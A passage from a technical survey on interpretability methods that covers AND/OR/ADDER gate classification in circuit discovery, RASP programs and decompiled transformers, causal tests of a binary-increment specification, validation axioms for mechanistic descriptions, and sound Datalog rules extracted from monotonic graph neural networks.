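| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

All three circuits consist of the facts `feeds(a1,b)` and `feeds(a2,b)`, so no kernel or clause that uses only connections can tell them apart.

Interventions can, but the direction matters. Noising starts from a normal run and corrupts one signal. Denoising starts from a corrupted run and restores one signal. For A₁, the value of B changes as follows:

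| Intervention | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising: A₁ goes from 1 to 0 while A₂ = 1 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 2 → 1 |
| Denoising: A₁ goes from 0 to 1 while A₂ = 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

Noising one input misses an OR gate because the other input is enough to activate it, and denoising one input misses an AND gate because the gate needs both. Most methods for finding circuits use noising. A method that removes connections one at a time, such as ACDC, drops the first input of an OR gate that it tests and keeps the second, which has become essential. The search order determines which input is kept, so a single mechanism can produce circuits with different wiring.

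Chen and colleagues therefore search with both noising and denoising. They classify connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER. In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, the inputs of OR gates almost always came from heads with the same function, as one would expect of backups, while the inputs of AND gates typically came from heads with different functions.

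Searching in both directions also made the results more consistent. For circuits of 1,000 connections on this task, it reduced the average difference between two ACDC runs by about 22 connections. The combined circuits reproduced the model's answers about as well as circuits from noising alone, but removing them from the model impaired it more, which suggests they contain more of the relevant components.

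The classification depends on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will include ADDER connections that the denoising circuit omits, and these will look like AND connections. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by giving both circuits the same number of connections. Their claim that any circuit is a combination of the three gates is also too strong. A component that responds when exactly one of two signals is present changes under both noising and denoising, so the method would classify it as an ADDER.

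### Gate types as predicates

Gate types would be a natural addition to the vocabulary of an ILP system. The simplest way is to replace `feeds` with three predicates, one for each type. A clause could then describe a component with a backup source:

```
sig(C) :- or_input(C,A,M), or_input(C,B,M), A \= B.
```

Labels for single connections are not always enough. Suppose that an attention head M needs one signal for its query and another for its key, and can get each from two sources. It is then active if (A₁ or A₂) and (A₃ or A₄). Labelling all four connections as OR would not record which sources can replace each other. To express this, each gate has to become an object with its own inputs:

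```
gate(c, g1, or, m).     input(g1, a1).    input(g1, a2).
gate(c, g2, or, m).     input(g2, a3).    input(g2, a4).
```

Searching in both directions would not produce these facts. If the search visits the sources in order, noising drops A₁, keeps A₂, drops A₃ and keeps A₄. Denoising finds no effect for A₁ or A₂ and leaves them restored, then finds an effect for both A₃ and A₄. The method would therefore miss A₁ and label A₂ as AND, A₃ as OR and A₄ as ADDER, although all four have equivalent roles.

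Corrupting two sources at once reveals the correct groups. M stops responding after corrupting both A₁ and A₂, or both A₃ and A₄, but continues after corrupting both A₁ and A₃. A component with ten sources has 45 such pairs, so testing them all is feasible for a small circuit but takes a lot of computation for a whole model.

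## Whole transformers rewritten as programs

Unlike the programs for single attention heads, a program for a whole transformer also has to describe the information that the heads move and what the feed-forward layers compute.

### RASP

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced a small programming language for this purpose, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language (RASP). A RASP program receives a sequence of tokens and returns a sequence of the same length. It has three main kinds of operation:

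- `select` checks every pair of positions and records which pairs meet a condition, such as having the same token.
- `aggregate` gives each position the average of some value over the positions it selected.
- Elementwise operations change the value at each position separately, for example by adding 1.

A `select` and an `aggregate` together correspond to an attention head, and elementwise operations correspond to a feed-forward layer.

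The following program counts how often each token occurs in a text that starts with the marker §:

```
same   = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
start  = select(indices, 0, ==)
share  = aggregate(same or start, indicator(indices == 0))
count  = 1/share - 1
```

The first line selects all positions with the same token, and the second selects the marker. The indicator is 1 at the marker and 0 elsewhere. For the five symbols § a b a a, the program runs as follows:

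```
      §   a   b   a   a     share   count
§     1   0   0   0   0     1       0
a     1   1   0   1   1     1/4     3
b     1   0   1   0   0     1/2     1
a     1   1   0   1   1     1/4     3
a     1   1   0   1   1     1/4     3
```

Each "a" selects four positions, one of which is the marker, so the marker's share is 1/4 and the count is 4 − 1 = 3. The counting heads in GPT-2 use the same method when they divide their attention between a word and the first token.

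The selection is a relation between positions, which two clauses can express:

```
selects(I,J) :- token(I,T), token(J,T).
selects(I,J) :- position(I), first(J).
```

Unlike these clauses, the `aggregate` step produces a result that depends on how many positions match, not only on whether any do.

RASP also has the limits of a transformer. A program cannot loop a number of times that depends on the input, and whether one position selects another depends only on the values at those two positions. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Weiss and colleagues trained a transformer on both the outputs and the attention patterns of one of their programs. It reached 99.9 per cent accuracy with similar attention patterns, but this does not show that training on outputs alone would find the program.

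Researchers have since defined several dialects of RASP. RASP-L, from *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), is a restricted version for models in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, as in most language models. B-RASP allows only true and false as values, and C-RASP adds counts.

### Transformers and first-order logic

B-RASP connects transformers to logic. Lu, Schmidt and Zhao (2026), in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, build on a theorem that Yang, Chiang and Angluin proved in 2024. It concerns idealised transformers in which each head looks at exactly one position, never a later one. These transformers recognise exactly the sets of strings that first-order logic can define using the order of positions. For example, this formula defines the strings in which every "a" has a "b" somewhere after it:

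∀x ( a(x) → ∃y ( x < y ∧ b(y) ) )

The variables x and y stand for positions, a(x) means that position x holds an "a", and < is the only relation between positions. No such formula can define the even-length strings of a's, so no transformer of this kind can recognise them at every length.

The theorem does not cover real transformers, which use softmax and so spread attention over many positions. One small softmax transformer learned to recognise even-length strings of a's on inputs of up to 150 symbols. The theorem also describes only what the idealised transformers can compute, not what a network learns in training.

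### Networks built to become programs

One way to get a program from a trained network is to restrict its design before training. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) designed transformers that convert exactly into Python. Every component reads a fixed set of named variables and writes its result to a new one. In the basic type of attention head, each query value matches exactly one key value, and the head attends only to the nearest match. Feed-forward layers are lookup tables. The network holds probabilities over the possible choices during training, and the most likely choices then become the program.

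Such a program matches its transformer exactly by construction. On five of seven tasks, including reversing and sorting short strings, the programs were more than 99 per cent accurate. They reached 98.4 per cent on a double counting task and 75.7 per cent on listing tokens by frequency. The inputs had at most 8 tokens, or 16 for two tasks with brackets. Accuracy fell on longer inputs, and in the hardest setting ordinary transformers were more accurate by more than 50 percentage points.

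Exact code can still be hard to understand. One sorting program had about 300 lines, not counting the weights of its final classifier. Part of one head looks like this:

```
if position in {1, 2}:
    return token == "1"
if position in {3, 4, 5, 6}:
    return token == "4"
```

If the head finds a 1, it makes a 1 more likely near the start of the output, and if it finds a 4, it makes a 4 more likely further on. Each line is clear, but the code contains no general rule for whether one number is smaller than another. The sorting program that Weiss and colleagues wrote by hand needed only two layers and one head, while the best learned program used three layers with eight heads each.

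### Decompiling ordinary transformers

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, start from transformers with the standard design and training. Their dialect, D-RASP, uses softmax, and the condition in a `select` can be any table of scores for pairs of values. The method has three steps:

1. They translate the whole network into a D-RASP program. It starts with variables for tokens and positions, and each route that information can take through the network gets a variable of its own.
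2. They prune the program by intervention. Each connection has a gate that can replace its contents with a constant. Training the gates removes as many connections as possible while keeping the output close to the original.
3. Where the predictions survive the change, they replace the remaining tables and feed-forward operations with simple ones from a library, such as "the key equals the query".

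Transformers rescale each vector by a factor that depends on the vector itself. The translation is exact if a constant can replace this factor.

The unpruned program can be enormous. In a model with four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, so 2 variables become 20,000 after four layers. The number of `select` lines grows with the square of the number of variables, since a head may compare any two of them. A one-layer model for finding the most frequent letter gives 56 lines, and a four-layer model gives 16,201,616. Pruning reduced both to the same three lines. Bakalova (2026) explains that these lines average all the tokens equally and output the letter with the highest share. In practice, the method prunes in stages and never writes out the full program.

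### A recovered copying program

A more relational program came from a model that copies a list of numbers in which no number occurs twice. In simplified form, without the special treatment of markers, it is:

```
prev   = select(query=position, key=position, key == query - 1)
a1     = aggregate(prev, token)
match  = select(query=token, key=a1, key == query)
a2     = aggregate(match, token)
output = a2
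```

The first two lines store the preceding token at each position. The next two find the position whose preceding token equals the current one and fetch the token there. Suppose the list is 7 3 5 and the model has written the first 7 of the copy, so that the input is "7 3 5 | 7". The last 7 matches the position of the 3, because a 7 precedes it, and the program outputs 3. One clause describes the same step:

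```
predict(I,T) :- token(I,S), before(P,I), token(P,S),
                next(P,J), token(J,T).
```

This is the pattern of previous-token and induction heads from the indirect-object circuit. The program defines it once for all positions, whereas a circuit for fixed-length inputs would need a connection from every possible match position.

Other recovered programs need no relation between positions. One model had to predict which brackets could come next in well-nested strings with at most four open brackets. Its program only computes the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. Another bracket may open if

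share(opening) − share(closing) < 4 × share(marker)

The marker occurs once, so its share serves as the unit for counting. When the input so far is the marker, two opening brackets and one closing bracket, their shares are 1/4, 2/4 and 1/4. The opening share exceeds the closing share by 1/4, which is less than 4/4, so another bracket may open. A feature vector of three numbers holds everything this program uses, just as the letter shares hold everything the most-frequent program uses.

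### Which models can be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained models with one, two or four layers and one, two or four heads per layer. The models used vectors of 16, 64 or 256 numbers. Training inputs had up to 50 tokens, and test inputs had up to 150. They counted a model as generalising if it was at least 90 per cent accurate on the longest inputs, and counted decompilation as successful if the program reproduced all the relevant predictions on at least 90 per cent of inputs.

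| Tasks | Generalised to longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic tasks on which decompilation failed were copying lists with repeated symbols, adding binary numbers, and deciding whether the number of 1s is even. Among the formal languages, decompilation worked for nested brackets with maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12 but not 3. A failure may therefore depend more on how a particular network solves the task than on how difficult the language is.

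When training was repeated with ten random seeds, the pattern had exceptions in both directions. For interleaved majority votes, no model generalised, but two could be decompiled. For copying lists in which no adjacent pair of items occurs more than once, all ten models generalised, but only seven could be decompiled.

Part of the difference between the two groups comes from the test. The program has to match the network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including inputs where a model that does not generalise makes erratic mistakes. Huang and colleagues repeated the first pruning stage for six models that were nearly perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but did poorly on the longest ones. When they required agreement only up to 50 tokens, the stage succeeded for three of the six. The other three remained too complex even on inputs they handled well.

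A short program may also contain operations that are hard to read. The library could replace only 34 per cent of the `select` operations and 19 per cent of the feed-forward operations in the published programs. In the sorting program, for example, the condition remains a large table of scores, and a person has to notice that the scores are highest for numbers slightly larger than the current one. Library operations can also reduce fidelity, which fell from 92 to 80 per cent for one majority program and from 94 to 86 per cent for one counting program.

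Programs help to decide when two networks share a mechanism. All ten models trained to find the most frequent letter yielded the same program, although they had seven different wiring patterns after pruning. Models with different circuits can share a program because it does not specify which layer or head performs each step. However, each of these models learned only one artificial task, and Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a short program could describe a whole language model.

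### Testing a specification of binary increment

Lu and colleagues work in the opposite direction. They start with a B-RASP program and test whether a trained network contains its operations. The task is to add 1 to a binary number, such as 1011 → 1100. For each bit k, counted from the left, the program has three variables:

- B(k) is the input bit.
- C(k) is the carry, which is 1 if all the bits to the right of k are 1.
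- Y(k) is the output bit, which is 1 if exactly one of B(k) and C(k) is 1.

```
          k=1   k=2   k=3   k=4
B          1     0     1     1
C          0     1     1     1
Y          1     1     0     0
```

The last bit has nothing to its right, so its carry is always 1. The rule for carries is naturally recursive:

```
carry(K) :- last(K).
carry(K) :- next(K,J), one(J), carry(J).
```

This task is theoretically interesting because a finite-state machine that reads the number bit by bit needs exponentially many states as the number gets longer, while a two-layer transformer needs far fewer parameters.

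The three equations form a causal model, so one can change a variable and calculate the effect. For example, replacing the carry into the first bit of 1011 with that of 0111, which is 1, should change the first output bit from 1 to 0. To test the network, Lu and colleagues run it on both numbers and copy part of an activation from the second run into the first. They search for the single direction in the activations that makes such swaps work best, then score it on new pairs by the share of swaps after which the network's output agrees with the causal model. Chance is 0.5.

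The network has two layers with two heads each and vectors of 128 numbers. For 16-bit numbers, the average scores over five training runs were:

| Place in the network | Input bit B | Carry C | Output bit Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| First feed-forward layer | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| Second attention layer | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Second feed-forward layer | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

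As the specification predicted, the input bit scored highest after an attention layer, and the carry and the output bit scored highest after feed-forward layers. The best scores stayed at 0.95 or above for numbers of 8 to 24 bits. An untrained network scored about 0.5. A trained one-layer network reached only 0.61 for its worst variable, and a network trained without a penalty on large weights reached 0.53.

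The study also shows that probes are not enough. Linear probes detected all three variables with at least 97 per cent accuracy, but swapping activations along the probes' directions gave scores of only 0.68 to 0.82.

The variables appeared in a sensible order during training, with the input bit emerging at around step 14,500, the carry at 16,000 and the output bit at 17,200. All three emerged after the network had memorised its training examples, by about step 1,800, and before it could reliably solve new ones, at step 18,600.

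In one control, Lu and colleagues replaced the last equation with "Y is 1 if both B and C are 1". The score for Y fell to 0.52, as expected, but the scores for B and C stayed at 0.98 and 0.96, which is puzzling. Every score compares the network with the causal model's predicted output. Under the false equation, that output is 0 whenever there is no carry, so changing the input bit should usually have no effect, and one would expect the score for B to fall too.

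There is also little evidence about long carries. Only two of the 65,536 possible 16-bit numbers carry into the first bit, namely a 0 or a 1 followed by fifteen 1s. For 24-bit numbers, a random test set of 25,000 would probably include none that end in sixteen 1s, so the network's perfect test accuracy is little evidence of how it handles them.

The specification also omits the step in which attention gathers the bits to the right, which none of the three variables represents. It assigns the carry to a feed-forward layer, but such a layer works on one position at a time, so attention must gather those bits first. The experiment therefore supports the predicted values at three stages but does not test how the carry depends on bits at other positions.

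### Four conditions for a valid description

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose checks for every step of a description. They divide the network into steps and pair each with a step of the description. One function, α, translates the network's activations into the description's terms, and another, γ, translates back. The four main conditions, which they call axioms, are:

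| | Same intermediate state | Same final output after a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| **One step at a time** | Component equivalence: give the description the network's previous state, and compare the next state | Component replaceability: replace one step of the network with the described step |
| **All steps so far** | Prefix equivalence: run the description from the input, and compare its state with the network's | Prefix replaceability: replace all the network's steps up to this point |

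For example, with x as the input, prefix equivalence for step i requires

α(network's state after step i) = description's state after step i

with a probability of at least 1 − ε over the inputs. The conditions for all steps so far are necessary because small errors in single steps can add up. The value of ε is an error rate that researchers estimate from a sample, so even a very low one does not guarantee that the description holds for every input, as sound rules do for some graph networks.

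The decompiled programs only had to match final predictions. The swaps in the increment study change an internal state, but their effect is also judged by the final output. Palumbo and colleagues criticise this kind of test for not comparing the internal states directly.

### A network that checks all assignments

Their main example is a two-layer transformer for the logic puzzle 2-SAT. Each puzzle has ten conditions, such as "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or not x₂", on up to five variables. The network must decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that all ten conditions hold, and it is 99.76 per cent accurate.

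In this description, the first layer turns the text into a list of conditions, storing each at the position of its second variable. In the second layer, 34 neurons check the 2⁵ = 32 possible assignments, and a single neuron may respond to several of them. The network then answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is sufficiently active.

For the first step, the states matched on every test input when "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" counted as the same condition, but the error rate was 84.9 per cent when the order mattered. Replacing the first layer's activations with standard ones for each condition changed the final answer in about 4.2 per cent of cases.

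Palumbo and colleagues compared two descriptions of the 34 neurons. In the simple one, each neuron has a list of assignments and is active if any of them satisfies the puzzle. In the other, a decision tree describes each neuron, so an assignment can also make it less active. The error rates below are upper ends of 95 per cent confidence intervals:

| What has to agree | Simple lists | Decision trees |
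|---|---|---|
| The states of all 34 neurons | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| The final answer after replacing the first two steps | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The simple lists reproduce the answers better but describe the neurons less accurately. This is probably because the simple description solves every puzzle correctly if the lists together cover all 32 assignments. It then disagrees with the network only where the network is wrong, which is in about 0.24 per cent of cases. The face rules had high fidelity for the same reason. Comparing only the answers would therefore favour the less accurate description of the neurons.

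The error rates for the neurons look high partly because a whole state counts as wrong if any neuron in it is wrong. If errors were independent, 18.2 per cent would correspond to about 0.6 per cent per neuron, and 30.9 per cent to about 1.1 per cent.

The translation back into activations also affects the results. Palumbo and colleagues count a neuron as active at a threshold of 0.5, but set each active neuron to 2. Without this amplification, the error rate for the final answer rose to 13.5 per cent for the simple lists and 24.9 per cent for the trees.

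How one decides which states count as the same can matter even more. They also tested an earlier description of a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. Rounding the states of the second step to one decimal place gave an error rate of 100 per cent, but when they treated states as equal if they had the same effect on later steps, the description matched on every test input.

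## Datalog rules with guarantees for graph neural networks

For certain graph neural networks, a description can be proved to hold for all inputs, which testing on a sample can never show. These networks take graphs as input, so the facts about objects and relations are given and don't have to be extracted from activations.

### Facts in, facts out

A common task for graph neural networks is to fill gaps in a knowledge graph. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2026), in *From monotonic graph neural networks to datalog and back*, use a book recommender for one reader as an example:

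```
author(dostoevsky, crime_and_punishment).
author(dostoevsky, the_idiot).
likes(crime_and_punishment).
```

Each object becomes a node with a feature vector, which has a 1 for every property of the object and a 0 for every other property. Each fact with two arguments becomes a connection, whose type depends on the predicate. In every layer, a node v combines its own vector with those of its neighbours:

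new v = σ( A v + Σ_c B_c (sum of the vectors of v's neighbours of type c) + bias )

A and the B_c are weight matrices, with one B_c for each type of connection, and σ is a fixed function, as in other networks. Some networks use the maximum or average of the neighbours' values instead of the sum. After the last layer, a property counts as true if its value reaches a threshold, so the output is again a set of facts.

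Datalog is a simple logic-programming language that suits such data. Its rules contain only variables and names as arguments, never compound expressions such as "the successor of N", so only finitely many facts can follow from a finite set. The clause for the tower is a Datalog rule, and so is this one:

```
recommend(Z) :- author(X,Y), author(X,Z), likes(Y).
```

The rule recommends *The Idiot*, but it also recommends *Crime and Punishment*, because Y and Z can be the same book. Adding the condition `Y \= Z` prevents this, and the form of Datalog in this research allows such inequalities.

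Let T_r(D) be the facts that one application of rule r derives from a dataset D, and let T_N(D) be the facts that network N outputs for D. The rule is sound for the network if

T_r(D) ⊆ T_N(D) for every dataset D.

A rule is sound if the network produces every conclusion the rule does, though the network may also produce others. A rule is complete if it produces every conclusion the network does, and a rule that is both sound and complete is equivalent to the network. A rule can have high fidelity without being sound, because a single counterexample on any dataset, however unusual, makes it unsound.

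### A one-layer network

Suppose that `r(X,Y)` means that person X owns record Y, `b(Y)` that Y is a jazz record, and `head(X)` that X is a jazz fan. A network with one layer adds up the property b over everything a person owns, with a weight of 1, and outputs `head` if the sum is at least 1. The candidate rule is:

```
head(X) :- r(X,Y), b(Y).
```

Nobody can test the rule on every dataset, since there are infinitely many. But two small ones, built from the rule's own conditions, are enough:

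```
X and Y differ:     r(p,s).  b(s).     sum = 1, so head(p)
X and Y coincide:   r(p,p).  b(p).     sum = 1, so head(p)
```

The second case makes no sense for people and records, but the rule allows it. Any dataset to which the rule applies contains a copy of one of these two cases, possibly with other names and more facts. The names don't affect the network's output, and extra facts can only increase the sum. The output therefore always reaches the threshold, so the rule is sound.

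This argument works because the network is monotonic, meaning that adding facts never lowers an output. Now let the network also add up a second property c, "is a heavy metal record", with a weight of −1. Both small datasets still give 1, but this one breaks the rule:

```
r(p,s).  b(s).  r(p,t).  c(t).         sum = 1 − 1 = 0, so no head(p)
```

Stricter conditions don't make the rule sound. A rule that requires ten different jazz records still fails for somebody who also owns ten metal records. A sound rule would have to exclude metal records with a condition such as `not owns_metal(X)`, but the Datalog rules in this research have no negation.

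The case in which variables coincide matters when a network counts. If the weight of b in the original network is 0.5 instead of 1, a person needs two jazz records, and this rule is sound:

```
head(X) :- r(X,Y), b(Y), r(X,Z), b(Z), Y \= Z.
```

Without the inequality, Y and Z could be the same record, and the sum would be only 0.5. A network that takes the largest value cannot count in this way, so for such networks Tena Cucala and colleagues need only the dataset in which all the variables differ.

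### Whole networks as Datalog programs

*Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs* introduced monotonic graph networks that combine neighbors' values by taking the largest. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023), in *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog*, extended the approach to sums. They proved that each such network is equivalent to a Datalog program that an algorithm can compute from the network's weights.

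The result holds even though a person can own any number of records and a rule has a fixed number of variables, because neighbours beyond a certain number don't change the answer. With a weight of 0.5 and a threshold of 1, two jazz records are enough to reach the threshold, so a third makes no difference.

The equivalence holds for a single application of the rules. Each layer passes information along only one connection, so the network cannot express recursive relations such as `leads_to`, which covers paths of every length.

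### Normal training produces no sound rules

To guarantee that a network is monotonic, researchers usually allow no negative weights. Ordinary training has no such restriction. Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, examined the popular R-GCN design, in a version with two layers that add up their neighbours. Some of their data should have made rules easy to learn. They took existing knowledge graphs about word meanings (WN) and general knowledge (FB), and added the consequences of known rules of these kinds:

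```
hierarchy:   s(X,Y) :- r(X,Y).
symmetry:    r(Y,X) :- r(X,Y).
cup:         p(X,Y) :- r(X,Y), s(Y,Z), t(W,X).
exception:   t(X,Y) :- r(X,Y), not s(Y,Z).
```

The exception rule applies only if Y has no connection of type s at all.

They proved that no Datalog rule was sound for any normally trained network, even one with 99.66 per cent accuracy. The proof generalises the example with metal records. They looked for a pattern of properties and connections that lowers an output further with every copy. In a two-layer network, they attach many new objects with this pattern to another new object, and connect that object to X. If adding enough copies can push the output below any threshold, no rule for that output can be sound. They found such a pattern for every output in a random sample of 1,000 patterns.

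The test for soundness is strict, because a rule fails it even if its only counterexamples are far from any realistic input. Suppose jazz records have a weight of 1.5 and metal records a weight of −0.001. The simple rule is then unsound only because it fails for people with one jazz record and at least 501 metal records. Unsound rules may therefore still describe a network well on ordinary data, but the result does show that high accuracy is no evidence that a rule is sound.

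Morris and colleagues then retrained the networks, setting every negative weight to zero after each training step. The last column of the table gives the share of the added rules without exceptions that were sound for these new networks. This share was always zero for the normal networks.

| Data and added rules | Accuracy, normal training | Accuracy, no negative weights | Added rules that became sound |
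|---|---|---|---|
| WN, hierarchy | 98.87% | 98.75% | 100% |
| WN, symmetry | 98.95% | 100% | 100% |
| WN, hierarchy with many more consequences | 99.66% | 99.67% | 98% |
| FB, hierarchy | 92.21% | 97.47% | 54% |
| FB, symmetry | 94.03% | 98.11% | 91% |
| FB, hierarchy with many more consequences | 98.87% | 99.67% | 52% |
| WN, hierarchy and exceptions | 89.00% | 66.87% | 52% |
| WN, cup and exceptions | 83.32% | 62.74% | 50% |

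When the data contained no exceptions, the restriction rarely reduced accuracy by much and often improved it. With exceptions, accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points on a test where guessing gives about 50 per cent. Adding a fact to a monotonic network's input can't remove any of its conclusions, so the network tends to learn a rule without its exception.

Nearly half of the hierarchy rules for FB stayed unsound, although the network was more than 97 per cent accurate. The conditions in these rules were not enough on their own for the network to derive the conclusions, so its predictions must have depended on other facts that usually accompany those conditions.

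A compromise is to set only the weights smallest in magnitude to zero, until a chosen share of the outputs is monotonic. On the WN data with hierarchy and exceptions, making one of the eleven outputs monotonic reduced accuracy from 89.0 to 79.5 per cent, and none of the added rules became sound. With six monotonic outputs, accuracy was 69.6 per cent and 30 per cent of the rules were sound. A partial guarantee thus reduced accuracy nearly as much as a full one.

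### Scoring pairs of objects

A graph network changes the properties of nodes but adds no connections. To predict new relations, the 2024 experiments gave each pair of related objects a node of its own, so the networks could only predict relations between objects that already occurred together in some fact. Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau (2025), in *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions*, removed this limit. Their networks compute a vector for each object, and a scoring function then rates every possible pair. One such function, RESCAL, is

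score of R(h,t) = hᵀ M_R t

where h and t are the vectors of the two objects and M_R is a matrix for the relation. If all the numbers are at least zero, larger entries in h or t never lower the score, so the whole system stays monotonic. Some other scoring functions cannot be monotonic. TransE, for example, measures a distance, which can grow when an entry in h grows.

The results below are for networks that take the largest value and use RESCAL. The first three datasets again contain added rules, and the last three are standard benchmarks.

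| Dataset | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, monotonic | Sound rules with one condition | Sound rules with two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN, hierarchy | 92.7% | 88.6% | 104 of 605 | 17,212 of 90,508 |
| WN, symmetry | 96.1% | 94.3% | 42 of 605 | 7,537 of 90,508 |
| WN, cup and exceptions | 78.0% | 73.2% | 31 of 605 | 5,006 of 90,508 |
| FB237v1 | 58.8% | 91.0% | 4,797 of 162,000 | not checked |
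| WN18RRv1 | 91.5% | 95.8% | 52 of 405 | 6,488 of 49,572 |
| NELLv1 | 58.9% | 70.6% | 144 of 980 | 30,154 of 186,592 |

The large gain on FB237v1 depends partly on the threshold. On the validation data, the normal network scored higher on a measure that covers all thresholds, at 0.96 against 0.61. The counts in the last column are also less impressive than they look, because adding any condition to a sound rule gives another sound rule.

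A very high count of sound rules can be a bad sign. For a network with a scoring function called NAM, 970 of the 980 possible one-condition rules were sound on NELLv1 because the network accepted almost everything. It found every true fact, but only 52 per cent of the facts it predicted were true.

The theory also reveals a weakness in how these networks handle relations. Consider the rule for grandparents:

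```
grandparent(X,Y) :- parent(X,Z), parent(Z,Y).
```

For a monotonic network that takes the largest value, Morris and colleagues show that such a rule can be sound only if a more general one is sound too, such as:

```
grandparent(X,Y) :- parent(X,Z1), parent(Z2,Y).
```

This second rule makes anybody with a child a grandparent of anybody with a parent. The network computes the vectors for X and Y separately, so it cannot check that X's child and Y's parent are the same person. The Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel has a similar limitation. The equivalent program consists of separate descriptions of X and Y that share no variables. A feature vector for each object could hold the same information if it had an entry for each pattern.

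### Averages and absurd rules

Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, studied networks that average over neighbours. Such a network can be non-monotonic even without negative weights. For example, if jazz records have weight 1 and the threshold is 0.5, the network outputs `head` for people whose collection is at least half jazz. A single jazz record gives an average of 1, but adding two records of other kinds lowers it to 1/3, below the threshold. First-order logic cannot define "at least half", so no Datalog program is equivalent to this network.

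Only very simple rules can be sound for these networks. Suppose that "X owns a jazz record" is a sufficient condition for `head`. It must remain sufficient if X also owns a million records with no properties. The average over X's records is then practically the same as if X owned no jazz, so the network must also output `head` for somebody who owns a single record with no properties. Therefore "X owns a record" is also a sufficient condition.

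Morris and Horrocks prove that, for a large class of rules without negation, every sound rule follows from sound rules that test only a single object X's own properties and whether X has any connection of a certain type. Each of these conditions is either true or false for X, so an ordinary feature vector can hold them all.

Checking such a rule requires one small dataset. The table gives averages over five training runs for networks without negative weights. The counts exclude rules that follow from shorter sound rules.

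| Dataset | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, no negative weights | Sound rules with conditions | Sound rules without conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUBM | 97.1% | 91.5% | 11.6 | 2 |
| WN, hierarchy | 99.5% | 99.8% | 22.6 | 0 |
| WN, symmetry | 99.4% | 100% | 0.4 | 0 |
| WN, hierarchy and exceptions | 86.2% | 71.6% | 53.6 | 0 |
| FB237v1 | 68.7% | 71.8% | 136 | 29 |
| WN18RRv1 | 93.7% | 95.5% | 0 | 0 |
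| NELLv1 | 75.2% | 93.4% | 1 | 0 |

Under the theorem, when the task is to predict relations, all the conditions of a sound rule must concern the same two objects in the same order. This excludes "r(Y,X) if r(X,Y)", so almost no rules were sound on the symmetry data, although the networks were 100 per cent accurate. In the 2024 study, however, networks that added up the values of neighbouring nodes had learned all of the symmetry rules soundly.

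Rules without conditions apply to everything. LUBM contains artificial data about universities, and one of its rules is:

```
publication(X).
```

This network classifies every professor, course and department as a publication. The rule is sound because it correctly describes the network's output on any dataset. Morris and Horrocks trace the network's mistake to publications in LUBM having no incoming connections, so a publication's node receives no information from other nodes. To recognise publications, the network must output "publication" when it has no evidence. Because it cannot count any fact as evidence against a conclusion, it must then output "publication" for everything else too.

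On FB237v1, 29 rules have no conditions, so the network predicts 29 relations for every pair of objects it considers. It was still more accurate than the normal network, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. A less extreme rule from LUBM classifies everyone who advises a student as an associate professor, or as an assistant professor in another training run.

### How much the sound rules cover

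Short sound rules may explain nearly all of a network's predictions or none of them. On WN18RRv1, Morris and Horrocks checked all 360,448 possible rules of the simple form and found none that was sound, although the network was 95.5 per cent accurate. On LUBM, sound rules of this form explained all but 22 of 1,990 correct predictions, partly because trivial rules count. For example, "everything is a publication" explains every correctly identified publication.

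For any prediction of a monotonic network, one can build a sound rule by turning every fact in the dataset into a condition and replacing the names with variables. Such a rule explains little, because it applies only to datasets that contain a copy of the original.

In their 2026 paper, Tena Cucala and colleagues obtain shorter rules by working backwards from the output and keeping only facts that contributed to it through a non-zero weight. In one example, an object a has property u1 and is connected to an object b, which also has u1, and to an object e, which does not. The network's value for u2(a) is 1.05, and the threshold is 0.5. The algorithm drops e and returns:

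```
u2(X) :- u1(X), e(X,Y), u1(Y).
```

The first condition is also unnecessary, because the value would still be 1.0 without it. In their experiments, removing redundant conditions typically left about four or fewer. They also extracted complete equivalent programs, but only for some of their networks.

Morris and Horrocks can also explain any prediction of a network that averages, but their rules must also limit how many neighbours an object has. On LUBM, these rules had 25 conditions on average. "X owns one jazz record and at most two records in total" is a sound condition for the network with the threshold of one half, but it applies to far fewer people than "X owns a jazz record".

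### Obstacles for language models

Negative weights are the first obstacle to similar guarantees for language models. Setting them to zero would prevent a model from learning that one word can cancel the effect of another, and language depends on this. For example, adding "never" to "Greg has lived in Italy" should change the conclusions a model draws. A monotonic language model would fail for the same reason as the monotonic networks on data with exceptions.

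Attention adds a second difficulty because it computes a weighted average. If a head spreads its attention evenly, the result is the same mean that caused problems for graph networks. Even when attention is uneven, a new token takes weight away from the others, as "twitter" did from "://" in the web address example.

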